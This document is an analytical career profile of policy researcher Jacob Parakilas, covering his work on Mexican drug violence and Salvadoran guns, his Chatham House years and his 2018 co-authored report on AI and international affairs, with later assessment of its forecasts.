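# The career of Jacob Parakilas, from weapons research to Chatham House and RAND Europe

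## Early work on weapons and armed violence

Before joining Chatham House in 2014, Jacob Parakilas studied weapons and the people who use them outside regular armies, first in Mexico's drug trade and then in El Salvador. Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is an independent policy institute in London that takes no positions of its own. Parakilas was deputy head of its US and the Americas Programme and stayed until 2019. In 2018 he co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* with Cummings, Roff and two others. He now analyses US foreign policy and defence at RAND Europe, the European arm of RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation that works for governments and other public bodies.

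In the timeline below, dates marked "stated" appear in a source, and those marked "inferred" are based on the order of his positions or on something he published at the time.

- Undated: master's degree at the University of St Andrews.
- Undated: World Security Institute and Arms Control Association, job titles unknown.
- 2007 (stated): starts work on student visas for the US government; end date unknown.
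- 2013 (stated): doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics (LSE).
- About 2013 to 2014 (inferred): head of weapons at Action on Armed Violence.
- 2014 to 2019 (stated): Chatham House.
- By September 2020 (inferred): consultant and defence columnist in Lagos, Nigeria.
- Between 2020 and 2025 (inferred): political-military team at the US Embassy in London.
- By November 2025 (stated): research leader at RAND Europe; start date unknown.

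Most of this chronology rests on short biographies of Parakilas, usually titled with only his name, which he presumably wrote or at least approved. Those at The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, and Aspenia Online, an Italian foreign policy site, give dates for his jobs. Those from his time at RAND, published by the Estonian defence institute ICDS, the ONE Conference in the Netherlands and The International Risk Podcast, give no dates. These three share whole phrases, including the number of policy wargames he coordinated at Chatham House. Because they draw on one text, their agreement adds very little evidence.

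The biographies are probably reliable about where he worked, since a named employer could contradict a false claim. Outside sources also support some of the entries. The LSE's repository holds his thesis, and a library of writing on gun policy lists him as an author of a report from Action on Armed Violence. His job titles are less certain. Prospect, a British magazine, credits him as "Assistant Project Director, US" at Chatham House, while The Diplomat describes him as deputy head for the whole of 2014 to 2019. He most likely began in the first post, was promoted, and later stopped mentioning it. Short biographies also omit details. The 2018 Chatham House biography includes the two arms control and security organisations, but later versions leave them out, and the ONE Conference version also omits his title at Action on Armed Violence.

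### Arms control, student visas and two degrees

Parakilas's biography in the 2018 report by Cummings and colleagues lists the US Department of Homeland Security, the Arms Control Association and the World Security Institute as earlier employers, without dates or job titles.

The Arms Control Association describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan membership organisation that provides authoritative information. It has also urged the US president, in a public statement, to press Israel and Iran to stop firing at each other, and called on Iran to let international nuclear inspectors return. The World Security Institute was the parent body of the Center for Defense Information, a US research group. According to a description on the website Solomon's Porch, the center favoured international cooperation over unilateral military force, wanted less reliance on nuclear weapons, and pressed for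 careful oversight of defence spending.

That one line of the biography is the only evidence for Parakilas's arms control work. There is no known article or report of his from either organisation. The line is also hard to reconcile with The Diplomat's account, in which his career started in 2007 with the visa job. Perhaps he was an intern or a student at one or both places before then, or held short posts there between the government job and the doctorate. Either would explain the missing titles, but both are guesses. The line is, however, consistent with the research interests in the same biography, which begin with nuclear weapons.

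Parakilas's government job was regulatory and had little to do with weapons. According to his ICDS biography, he certified American educational institutions at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, an agency within the Department of Homeland Security. Foreign students need a certified school before they can get a student visa.

According to The Diplomat, he then returned to university and earned his doctorate. The ONE Conference biography also lists his St Andrews master's degree in Middle East and Central Asian security issues but gives no year, so he could have earned it before or after the visa job. His academic research on violent non-state actors in the Middle East, which the 2018 biography mentions, may well date from that degree. At the LSE he continued to study armed groups, but in a different region.

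### The thesis on Mexico and the market of violence

Parakilas's doctoral thesis, *The Mexican drug "war"* (2013), covers drug-related violence in Mexico from late 2006, when Felipe Calderón became president, to the election of his successor, Enrique Peña Nieto, in mid-2012. The quotation marks in the title refer to the question he set out to answer, which was what kind of conflict this was. He had presented his answer to general readers a year earlier in *Between War and Crime?* (2012), an article for the foreign policy centre LSE IDEAS.

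By Parakilas's figures, drug-related killings rose from about 3,000 in 2007 to over 15,000 in 2010, and more than 45,000 people had died since 2006. But he noted that several Latin American countries had higher overall murder rates than Mexico, and that Mexico's violence around 2000 was itself well below its level in the 1970s and 1980s. He was struck by where and how people were killed. The killings clustered in the border states and along the trafficking routes, while much of the country saw only a small increase. They included beheadings, massacres of migrant workers and the murder of journalists, which seemed meant to send a message.

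There was some evidence for calling this a war. The traffickers carried military-style rifles, used encrypted communications, occasionally built their own armoured vehicles, and attacked soldiers and police head-on. Parakilas had two objections. He argued that an army cannot defeat drugs, because the profits are large enough to keep attracting new workers however hard the state hits the old ones. He also argued that the Mexican military was the wrong force for the job. It had trained to defend territory and had little counter-insurgency doctrine, and although it could fill in for outgunned police for a while, it could not do the work of a justice system.

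He thought the other common label, organised crime, was more accurate but still not right. Criminals normally make the most money by avoiding or corrupting the state. When they attack it directly, as the Sicilian Mafia did when it murdered the judge Giovanni Falcone in 1992, observers usually take this as a sign of weakness. In Mexico the direct attacks had gone on for five years and showed no sign of slowing, in a rich, cohesive country that he believed was in no danger of becoming a failed state.

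His alternative was the "market of violence". In the thesis, he hypothesized that the drug trade can, under certain circumstances, give non-political groups reasons to commit acts of violence not normally associated with criminals. These reasons come from the constraints the groups face, which the 2012 article divides into external and internal ones.

The main external constraint is the international prohibition of drugs. Unlike legal businesses, traffickers can't take a partner who cheats them to court, so only force or the threat of it regulates the market. Cheap global transport also lets producers work where labour is cheapest and sell where prices are highest, and Mexico lies between the Andean countries that grow most of the world's coca and the United States, the largest single drug market.

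Among the internal constraints he put the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) first. It sent so much traffic over the border that officials could not thoroughly inspect most of it. It also drew hundreds of thousands of Mexicans north to work in border factories, many of which later closed and left behind a poor workforce that the cartels could recruit. The weakness of the army, police and courts completed the picture. (Calling a treaty with two other countries an internal constraint is a little odd, and the line between the two groups is probably the loosest part of the scheme.)

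Together, these conditions rewarded violence where an ordinary market would punish it. Violence became what Parakilas called "a product, a service, and a market regulator". In the article he presents "market of violence" as his chosen term and credits no earlier writer for it, though he credits Anton Blok for a phrase about the expressive qualities of violence. This does not prove that he coined the term, and the thesis starts from the existing literature on violence, crime and warfare.

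Three empirical chapters then test the hypothesis. One covers turning points in Mexican history and in relations with the United States, as well as the difficulties of geography, with the border region around Ciudad Juárez and the violence in Guatemala as examples. Another compares the structures and strategies of selected trafficking organisations. The 2012 article shows why that comparison mattered to him. The Sinaloa Federation had a fairly traditional hierarchy, Los Zetas worked more like a franchise, and La Familia Michoacana resembled an insurgency, yet all of them had adapted to the same violent system. If such different groups behave alike, the cause is more likely to be their surroundings than any one group's character. The last of the three is about the effects of Mexican and American government strategies to control the violence.

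Parakilas concluded that drug violence in Mexico had the overall shape of a market of violence. He also saw developments toward the end of the period that gave some hope that the constraints would change and markedly weaken the incentive to fight. He had been less hopeful in February 2012, when he considered a real change in the constraints, such as legalising drugs or closing the border, extremely unlikely. He also doubted that Mexico could return to the old understanding under which the long-ruling PRI party left a few big traffickers alone if they kept the peace. There were now too many cartels for a deal to hold, Washington would reject it, and the government would be admitting defeat. The remaining possibilities were a long programme of police reform and job creation, which he hoped for, or a public that got used to the killing. He expected the violence to stay high for at least the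 immediate future.

The thesis is a single case study, examining one country in depth instead of comparing many. This is a fair choice because he hypothesized only that the drug trade *can* create such a market, and one well-documented example is enough to show that.

It is a much weaker basis for judging which constraints mattered most. Prohibition, Mexico's location and NAFTA all predated 2006, when there was far less killing, so none of them can explain by itself why killings rose so sharply after 2007. Something that changed in those years must be part of the explanation, and the government's campaign against the cartels is the obvious candidate. Evidence from Colombia and Rio de Janeiro suggests the same. Drugs were just as illegal there, yet traffickers in both places backed away from open confrontation once the authorities made the force of a crackdown depend on how violent a group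 was. If incentives can change that much under prohibition, then policing strategy matters a lot, which is difficult to see from Mexico alone.

The design is broader than it sounds because violence varied so much within Mexico that border states can be roughly compared with quiet ones. Guatemala offers another comparison. It was never a member of NAFTA, so if the same kind of violence developed there, the treaty may have mattered less than the 2012 article implies.

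### Head of weapons at Action on Armed Violence

After studying the drug trade, Parakilas became head of weapons at Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a London-based non-governmental organisation that works to reduce armed violence worldwide. Both the 2018 biography and the ICDS biography list this post, but neither gives dates. He most likely held it in 2013 and 2014, between his thesis and his time at Chatham House.

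AOAV grew out of the campaign against landmines. It was formerly called Landmine Action, according to James Madison University's directory entry *Action on Armed Violence*, and presumably took its present name in June 2010, the date of the last name change in the Charity Commission's *Governing document*. Landmines and unexploded ordnance still come first in its formal objects, but its work had spread well beyond them by the time Parakilas arrived. Since October 2010, according to J-PAL's *Action on Armed Violence*, it has run a global monitor of explosive violence, with a particular focus on weapons that affect a wide area when used in towns or cities. As head of weapons, Parakilas may well have contributed to the monitor, but his job title alone doesn't establish that.

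Parakilas is credited on one AOAV publication, *The Devil's Trade* (2014), a report on guns and violence in El Salvador that he wrote with his colleague Iain Overton. He had touched on a similar subject in the 2012 article, where he argued that Mexican cartels would not be so well armed without American guns.

According to the report, Salvadoran police seized 3,915 weapons between January and November 2011. Handguns made up nearly three quarters of them, with 1,817 pistols and 1,037 revolvers. Police also seized 405 shotguns and 224 rifles, but few military weapons such as machine guns, which Parakilas and Overton attribute to their rarity and higher value. The figures come from the newspaper *La Prensa Gráfica* and were almost three years old when the report appeared. Seizures are also a skewed sample, because police mostly find weapons that people carry around, and owners of expensive machine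 guns have good reason to leave them at home.

Parakilas and Overton noted in the report that carrying a gun in public was generally legal, though many businesses banned weapons on their premises. They also wrote that long, lightly populated beaches along the Pacific coast gave smugglers easy access by boat, and that the authorities lacked the equipment to stop them.

In *Arming the Conflict*, an article for the Latin America Working Group, Sarah Kinosian quoted at length from a 2014 AOAV report on El Salvador's guns. She did not name the report or its authors, but it is very probably *The Devil's Trade*, which matches in year and subject. The quoted passages describe four ways criminals get guns: from the legal civilian market, from military stockpiles, from guerrilla caches left over from the civil war of 1980 to 1992, and from abroad through criminal syndicates. AOAV considered the military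 stockpiles one of the country's greatest proliferation risks. They held thousands of weapons, including anti-tank weapons, with very little transparency, and sources in government and the gangs said it was easy to get weapons through corrupt soldiers or middlemen. Kinosian's own interviews supported the point about poor oversight.

He had described Mexico's guns as coming mainly from shops across the US border. In El Salvador, by contrast, many of the guns were already in the country, some of them in army storerooms, and stricter American gun laws would not affect those.

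Parakilas probably moved from AOAV to Chatham House in the autumn of 2014. One of the report's footnotes records a visit to the newspaper's website on 26 August 2014. AOAV published the report on 1 October, though he could have left some weeks earlier. He also wrote an article for Prospect, which credits him as a member of Chatham House, about why President Obama had pushed out Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary who resigned that November.

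## Deputy head of the US and the Americas Programme

The US and the Americas Programme was the Chatham House team that studied US politics and foreign policy. Parakilas worked there from 2014 to 2019. According to The Diplomat, his job was to explain the main issues in US foreign and domestic policy to non-American audiences. He wrote research reports, chaired public events and ran policy wargames, in which participants play governments or other actors in a crisis. It is unclear how much of the team's staff or budget he managed. The team's successor, the US and North America Programme, covers political, economic and security issues in North America and what they mean for the rest of the world.

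### Three titles in five years

Although his later biographies call him deputy head for the whole period, he probably got that title only in 2017 or 2018.

His author page at Prospect gives his earlier title, assistant project director, and lists two articles. One is the piece on Chuck Hagel's departure, which press reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Secretary Chuck Hagel Resigned* date to 24 November 2014. The other is about what America would gain from friendship with Cuba, and he presumably wrote it around December 2014, when President Obama began restoring relations. So he was most likely assistant project director at the end of 2014. In January 2017 he was "assistant head", according to the author notes in Wickett (2017), *America's International Role Under Donald Trump*. By about May 2018 he was introducing himself as deputy head at a Chatham House event.

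The first two titles may well describe the same post. Xenia Wickett, who led the team, was its "director" in October 2014 and its "head" in January 2017. If Chatham House renamed its directors, an assistant director would have become an assistant head without a promotion. Parakilas was deputy head for less than three of his five years at Chatham House, and he wrote his main reports on US foreign policy before he had that title.

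Wickett had earlier worked on South Asia at the US National Security Council. Leslie Vinjamuri, an academic from SOAS in London, succeeded her and was on her second day in the job at the time of the 2018 event. It is unclear when Wickett left. If there was a gap between them, Parakilas may have run the team for a while, but this is not in any of his biographies. He left in 2019, though the month is unknown.

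### How foreign elites saw the United States

In September 2016 Parakilas published *Elite Perceptions of the United States in Latin America*, a report on how people in influential jobs in government, business, non-profit organisations, universities and the media viewed the US in twelve Latin American and post-Soviet countries. He argued that other countries often receive a different message from the one Washington means to send, and that these misunderstandings can harm both US policies and relations with the US.

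An earlier study covered similar questions in Europe and Asia, and Wickett discussed it at an event in October 2014. According to the Carnegie Council's *Elite Perceptions of the United States in Europe and Asia* (2014), Asian leaders valued American hard power, while Europeans paid more attention to American values. Both thought better of American business than of the American government. *How the world's elites view the US*, published in The Conversation, noted a similar preference for Americans outside government among Parakilas's respondents, and explained that American officials have no choice but to deal with the hard cases.

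That is plausible, but the selection of respondents may also have contributed. Successful people in business and universities often choose to deal with American companies and colleagues, and they can stop if it goes badly. They have much less choice about American sanctions or visa rules.

Latin American elites also had a historical reason. Drawing on his study a few months later, Parakilas wrote that they still judged the US by its long record of interfering in its neighbours' affairs. The general public viewed the US mostly positively. A survey of elites is therefore a poor guide to public opinion in the region, though it covers many of the people Washington has to deal with.

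### Forecasting Trump's foreign policy

In the 2017 report, Wickett described how the programme had covered the US election. Between April and October 2016, it published seven short research papers by authors inside and outside Chatham House, each setting out what the main candidates would probably do in one area of foreign policy. After Donald Trump won, the authors cut the sections on Hillary Clinton and updated the rest to reflect Trump's cabinet choices and the new Congress. The team then added three chapters on new subjects and published the report in the week of the inauguration.

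Parakilas wrote two of its ten policy chapters. The one on Russia was an update of an election paper, and the one on Latin America was new.

In the Russia chapter, he expected Trump to differ from every other modern president because Trump saw alliances as transactions in which allies should pay for American protection. He thought Congress, the diplomatic corps and the military would resist if Trump tried to pull troops out of Europe or change the European security order too quickly.

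But none of them could control what the president said in public. Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, which deters only an attacker who believes they will do so. Trump had said he would consider a member's record of "contributing" to the US before agreeing to defend it. Parakilas argued that such statements could weaken NATO's deterrent without any formal change in policy.

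He also worried about how well Russia would understand the US. During the Cold War the two countries were enemies, but each knew broadly what the other wanted. Now Trump wanted better relations with Russia, while most of the foreign policy establishment saw it as an adversary to contain. He argued that a government this divided could not make its intentions clear because it had not settled them. His 2016 study had described how foreigners often misread American messages, but in this case the US might not have a consistent message for Russia to read.

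The Latin America chapter started from the fact that no candidate in 2016 had put forward a distinct policy for the region. Parakilas thought that American policies on immigration, trade and drugs would affect it anyway, even though Washington treated them largely as domestic matters. Trump had promised to renegotiate or leave NAFTA. He had the legal power to leave, but Parakilas listed three sources of opposition:

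- Canada and Mexico, the other two members, which had both indicated that they were willing to renegotiate.
- American businesses, which could lobby through the incoming commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross.
- Congress, whose members could lose their seats if a sudden withdrawal hurt the economy.

He concluded that NAFTA would most likely be renegotiated, and the three countries did sign a replacement agreement in November 2018. He also correctly expected Trump to tighten some measures against Cuba without fully reversing Obama's opening, partly because American companies in tourism, agriculture and infrastructure wanted to enter the market.

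The forecasts in his Russia chapter were more mixed. He was right that Congress would make it difficult to lift sanctions on Russia, and in July 2017 it passed a law that restricted Trump's power to lift them. But he took Trump's remark that Ukraine was a "European problem" as a sign that the US would not send lethal weapons, and the administration later approved the sale of anti-tank missiles. He also expected Trump to keep the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, at least in the near term. Trump kept it for more than a year before withdrawing in May 2018, so that forecast is hard to judge.

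Parakilas's forecasts seem to have been most accurate when he worked out who could block Trump and what they wanted. The forecasts on Ukraine and Iran relied more on Trump's campaign statements, which were often inconsistent. But these are only a handful of cases, and he was also right that Trump would keep the Guantánamo detention facility open, a forecast that needed no such analysis.

His view of NAFTA had changed in emphasis since his work on Mexico's drug war. In 2012 he had argued that the treaty helped the cartels by drawing workers north to factories that later closed. In 2017 he warned that leaving it could hurt trade in the American border states and push unpredictable flows of people and black-market goods into the US. The two positions are compatible because, once an economy has reorganised itself around a treaty, ending it can cause the same kind of disruption that introducing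 it did.

His position on drugs was much the same as before. He expected a return to the militarised policies of the Reagan years to anger a region that had long wanted Washington to pay more attention to demand at home.

### Chairing a debate on American empire

The 2018 event, "Empire in Retreat? The Future of the United States", took its title from a book by Victor Bulmer-Thomas, a former director of Chatham House. The transcript is undated, but the event must have taken place in May 2018 or soon after. One speaker quoted a US National Security Strategy from "December last year", which must be the one of December 2017, and an audience member asked about the recent American withdrawal from the Iran deal, which Trump announced on 8 May 2018.

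As chair, Parakilas joked that the panel should be able to deal with such a simple topic in ten or fifteen minutes. After the opening remarks, he noted that the speakers disagreed somewhat about the past, present and future of American power, but he gave no opinion of his own.

Bulmer-Thomas argued that the US had been an empire since independence, first by ruling territory and then, after the Second World War, by controlling international institutions. He said this empire had been retreating since the 1970s and that Trump was speeding up the retreat. He added that an empire can retreat without the country itself declining.

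Amy Pope, a former deputy homeland security adviser to Obama, argued that retreat would leave Americans less safe. Her main example was the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The White House had considered stopping all travel from the region, but projections reached a million cases, and officials decided the only way to protect Americans was to help end the epidemic there.

Vinjamuri rejected the word "empire". She argued that other countries had gained something from the institutions the US built, because they were worried rather than relieved to see it pull back. She also thought "retreat" was misleading, since Trump was pressing hard on Iran and North Korea and had mainly given up on working with allies.

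Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because the worry of allied elites fits both accounts. Bulmer-Thomas had borrowed the historian Charles Maier's definition of empire, in which allied elites accept subordination abroad in return for security at home. Elites who had made that bargain would also worry if the empire withdrew. Her second argument resembles what Parakilas wrote in 2017, when he described Trump's approach as inward-looking and transactional but also expected a heavy emphasis on security.

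### The Simulation Centre and seven wargames

According to his ICDS biography, Parakilas was in charge of developing an operational concept for Chatham House's Simulation Centre and coordinated seven policy wargames. An operational concept is a plan for how people will use a new facility or capability. For a simulation centre, it would normally cover the purpose of the exercises, who takes part, the staff and equipment needed, and how a session runs. No public copy of the concept exists, so it is hard to separate his ideas from his colleagues'.

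Chatham House's *Simulation Centre* describes the finished facility as a place for scenario planning and simulation exercises. An organisation can sponsor an exercise and design it with Chatham House, bring its own staff to test their plans, or hire the room for a meeting. The room seats up to 24 people around a table and has a bank of four screens for maps and news feeds. Participants get tablets and laptops to message each other in role. Technicians work from a control room, and participants can practise giving interviews in a crisis in an adjoining television studio.

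Chatham House held its first scenario exercise in 2017, according to On Think Tanks' *Immersive experiences and simulations are helping think tanks adapt* (2019). The participants, who included Prince Harry, had to respond to a humanitarian emergency that required landmine clearance. Parakilas had come to Chatham House from an organisation rooted in the campaign against landmines, but nothing connects him to this exercise.

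The subjects, dates and findings of his seven wargames are not public. The best available guide to how they might have run is the centre's cyber simulations for the financial sector, which On Think Tanks describes in some detail:

1. The organisers prepare a scenario, with emails, news reports and social media accounts to make it convincing.
2. Participants either play a role or appear as themselves, representing their own organisation or a fictional one.
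3. Over an afternoon or a day, they face a series of crises and have to decide what to do as the situation changes.
4. The organisers examine which responses worked best and what did most to limit the damage.

A related project put senior executives at the centre of a simulated cyberattack. Cybil Portal's *Cyber Simulation Exercises for C-Suite* dates the project from April 2018. The organisers introduced new developments, known as "live injects", during the exercise to test how the executives made decisions and communicated.

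Parakilas's games probably differed in content from these cyber exercises, which tested how companies would cope with an attack. In a policy wargame, people usually play governments. On Think Tanks also mentions simulations of geopolitical crises and negotiations between states, which are a closer match to his games.

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Wargaming Handbook*, a British defence guide, treats lessons learned as the last step of a wargame. Any lessons from these seven wargames have stayed private. There may be good reasons for that, since officials are likely to play more frankly if nobody will publish their mistakes, and a sponsor may not want its weaknesses known. Running seven wargames is evidence of experience, but without published lessons there is very little evidence of how useful they were. Even a detailed report would have limits, because a single game follows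 only one of the many ways a crisis could go and can't show how likely it is.

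## The 2018 Chatham House report on artificial intelligence

Chatham House published *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs: Disruption Anticipated* on 14 June 2018, when Parakilas was deputy head of the US and the Americas Programme. It was a joint report by his team and the International Security Department, which studies weapons, cybersecurity and human security (the safety of people rather than states). The main funding came from the Chatham House Director's Research and Innovation Fund.

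Cummings and colleagues looked at how AI might affect war, human security and the economy over the next 10 to 15 years, so their forecasts end between 2028 and 2033. They left out medicine, public health and law, and planned to cover disinformation in later work.

Parakilas wrote the introduction and the conclusions with Hannah Bryce, a former assistant head of the International Security Department who had researched explosive weapons. Three specialists wrote the chapters in between:

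- M. L. Cummings, a Duke University professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that AI could not yet cope with the uncertainty of combat and that expertise was moving from defence companies to commercial ones.
- Heather Roff, an Oxford researcher on the ethics of military technology, argued that AI could help predict and respond to humanitarian crises, provided that access to it was fair.
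- Kenneth Cukier, a senior editor at The Economist, argued that AI would reshape work and create wealth without spreading that wealth more equally.

Cummings and Roff had already published their chapters as separate papers in 2017, and the executive summary is unsigned. Only the introduction and conclusions are good evidence of what Parakilas thought, and his ideas there cannot be separated from Bryce's.

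### Three roles for AI

In the introduction, Parakilas and Bryce described politics as one of the hardest human activities to automate because it is a way of weighing competing objectives. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a built system that could perform at a level comparable to a human brain across all tasks, would probably take "decades, or perhaps centuries". Even if it came sooner, they expected people to resist handing over responsibility. They therefore assumed that humans would keep making the top-level decisions, and asked how AI would change the information those humans receive and how quickly they have to act. They divided AI's uses into analytical, predictive and operational roles.

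In an analytical role, AI looks for patterns in large amounts of data. The report's main example is a system that monitors the sensors used to check whether countries are complying with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons treaty. The work requires specialist training but is tedious, and a machine would not get bored. According to the report, the system might raise many false alarms at first, but its accuracy should improve quickly as human specialists correct it.

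That last step is probably too optimistic. Specialists can correct the system's false alarms, but no alarm alerts them when it misses a real violation. Real violations are also rare, so the system would have few examples to learn from.

The predictive role, in which negotiators might use AI to forecast the other parties' positions and tactics, was more speculative. Parakilas and Bryce doubted that there would ever be one clear standard of success for such forecasts. They also warned that differences between how machines and humans understand the world could lead to miscalculations. They thought this was more likely in negotiations, because the other parties are also trying to win and may have their own forecasting systems. According to the executive summary, predictive systems could have sharper effects than analytical ones, though later. If they became accurate and trusted, countries that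 had them could gain power over countries without them.

Operational roles cover machines that act in the physical world, such as autonomous vehicles and weapons. Parakilas and Bryce did not expect driverless trucks or crewless ships to change diplomacy directly, but thought the resulting loss of many jobs could cause wide economic and political disruption.

They were cautious about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack, unlike remotely piloted drones. An autonomous strike aircraft could stay in the air longer than a piloted one, and its owner could more easily afford to lose it, but it would be less flexible. They concluded that it was not inherently a more powerful weapon. They saw more potential in places where machines can react faster than people, such as space and cyberspace, and in swarms of small linked robots, though they thought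 it premature to call swarms ready for use. Cyberweapons that could learn and adapt were their one possible exception. (Parakilas returned to military autonomy in a 2020 column on AI in combat drones.)

Comparing aircraft one to one may understate the effect of expendability. Commanders with no pilots to protect can accept missions and losses they would otherwise rule out, and can send many cheap machines where a rival sends a few expensive ones. The balance of power could then shift even if each machine were worse than the aircraft it replaced.

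### The Tesla crash and the centaur

Parakilas and Bryce used a car accident to explain why machines and humans make different mistakes. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in self-drive mode drove at full speed into the side of a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Sunlight was reflecting off the truck's white trailer, and the car's sensors could not tell the trailer from the sky. The car neither braked nor gave a warning. Investigators put the ultimate responsibility on the driver, who had failed to oversee the car properly.

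A human driver would be very unlikely to make that mistake, but a machine never drives tired, distracted or drunk. Parakilas and Bryce attributed these differences to the fundamentally different ways humans and machines make decisions. A machine can therefore have a better overall safety record than a person and still fail in a situation that any person would find easy.

If humans and machines make different mistakes, each might be able to catch the other's. This was the argument for "centaurs", human-machine teams named after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth. The machine processes data, while the human checks and interprets the results and remains responsible. The US military had already tried such teams. Parakilas and Bryce thought they were the most promising arrangement for the foreseeable future, and expected AI to join human analysts gradually instead of replacing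 them. Even then, AI would have to work at least as well as people did, at a comparable cost.

They set a clear division of responsibility as an important condition. It has to be clear when the human should step in and who answers for the result, both for the individual operator and further up the chain of command. Without carefully designed and tested interfaces, a team can make mistakes that neither member would make alone, and each member can end up relying on the other.

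The Tesla crash is better evidence for this condition than for centaurs. The car and its driver were a team of this kind, with the software driving and the human supervising. The software made an error that an attentive person would have noticed, but the driver did not step in. Such a team needs both complementary abilities and a human who is paying attention when the machine fails, and staying attentive gets harder the more reliable the machine is. An analyst who has dismissed a thousand false alarms from a treaty sensor would face the same problem.

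Parakilas and Bryce also noted that human reactions might be too slow to defend against hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. In such cases, a person may be formally required to check a system's decisions but have no time to do so.

### Accountability and a ban on autonomous weapons

In the conclusions, Parakilas and Bryce gave a political reason for preferring centaurs. If ultimate responsibility stays with a human, the public can hold someone accountable, which they called a key tenet of liberal democracy.

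The obstacle was the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining to non-specialists how a complex AI system reaches its results. They argued that this makes it hard to assign responsibility for harm, especially when the harm is indirect or delayed. They also worried that strict liability rules could stifle innovation. Centaurs, or human-AI teams, solve only part of this problem. An official who approves a recommendation can take the blame for it, but has little control over it if they cannot judge the reasoning behind it.

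They wrote that moving towards a ban on autonomous weapons "could be a useful strategy", even if its exact terms were contentious. They reasoned that the argument about "killer robots" was drawing attention away from the much wider non-lethal uses of AI, and that settling it might make room to discuss those uses.

Parakilas and Bryce then reported Cummings's view that a ban would shrink the market for autonomous weapons but probably not stop the capability from advancing, because private companies were developing much of the underlying technology beyond the reach of state regulation. This is a good reason to expect a ban to be imperfect, but it could still be useful. Most countries have given up anti-personnel mines, although they are easy to make and the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against them. Neither Parakilas nor Bryce made this argument, though Parakilas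 had worked for an organisation that grew out of the landmine campaign.

Cummings's doubt has not been tested, because governments have not even agreed to negotiate a ban. They discuss autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries, any of which can block a decision. Halfway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

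Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text weakened over the last two days. Treaty supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed at about 3:30 on the final morning. Member countries instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

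Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, but Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The evidence about the United States comes mostly from campaigners. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), calling the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass could be half full or half empty.

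A ban could have made room to discuss other subjects only if governments had agreed on one fairly quickly. More than eight years after Parakilas and Bryce suggested it, governments are still arguing about whether to start negotiating. The main obstacle has been military powers that want fewer restrictions, more than the private laboratories that worried Cummings.

### The six recommendations

Parakilas and Bryce ended with six recommendations:

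1. Governments should invest in their own AI talent, so that expertise does not stay concentrated in the US and China or in a narrow part of the population.
2. Companies, foundations and governments should fund AI for humanitarian purposes, such as faster emergency responses, because it is unlikely to make an immediate profit.
3. People outside the technical professions should be able to learn what AI is and is not.
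4. Public and private developers should build strong working relationships, particularly in defence, because much of the innovation happens in commercial companies.
5. Engineers and policymakers should work together on clear codes of practice that spread the benefits of AI and manage its risks.
6. Developers and regulators should pay particular attention to the interfaces between humans and machines, and review them constantly.

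In presenting the fifth recommendation, Parakilas and Bryce wrote that regulating AI may be "fundamentally different from regulating arms or trade flows", but that policymakers should still draw lessons from both. The comparison may reflect Parakilas's background, since he had come to Chatham House from weapons research and had written about both gun smuggling and NAFTA, but it could just as easily have come from Bryce's research on explosive weapons. They did not link it to Parakilas's earlier work, which appears only in the author notes at the back. The recommendations may well have come from the whole group, since Cummings and Roff (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs*, presented shorter versions of all six under their own names.

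Parakilas and Bryce did not spell out the lessons or the differences either. One difference is that inspectors can count missiles and customs officers can open crates, while AI software is easy to copy and hard to see. Another is that the same software can have civilian and military uses. Cummings gave the example of drones that deliver packages, whose guidance system would probably look very similar to a missile's. Experience with arms control may be most useful for the specialised chips that AI runs on, because they are physical goods that cross borders.

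### The forecasts in late 2026

The forecast of "decades, or perhaps centuries" for AGI cannot yet be judged, but the longer end looks very unlikely. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, Lee (2026) cited a panel of experts and skilled forecasters whose median date was 2050, 32 years after the report. Lee also cited an investor's annual report that predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that some experts think even superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027. The panel's date may be too late. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. However, the panel counted only non-physical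 work, while Parakilas and Bryce used a broader definition that is harder to meet. Their practical advice holds up less well than their forecast. They told policymakers to focus chiefly on nearer-term tasks because AGI was so far off, which is difficult to defend when serious forecasts include 2027.

Parakilas and Bryce expected near-term effects to be diffuse and subtle, but they have not been. The Chatham House podcast *AI wars* (2026) covered AI systems already in use in Iran, Venezuela and Ukraine, and the US government's decision to label the American AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it usually reserves for Chinese or Russian firms. Their fourth recommendation now looks far-sighted, because the Anthropic dispute arose between a defence ministry and a commercial developer. They were also more accurate about autonomous weapons. Activists cited by ABC News say armed drones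 that can strike targets independently have been used in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. Humans have kept the top-level decisions, as the two expected. Albania named an AI system as a minister in 2025, but its prime minister remained responsible for it. The use of armed drones suggests that machines are taking over decisions from the bottom up, starting with individual strikes, which a forecast about presidents and foreign ministers could easily miss.

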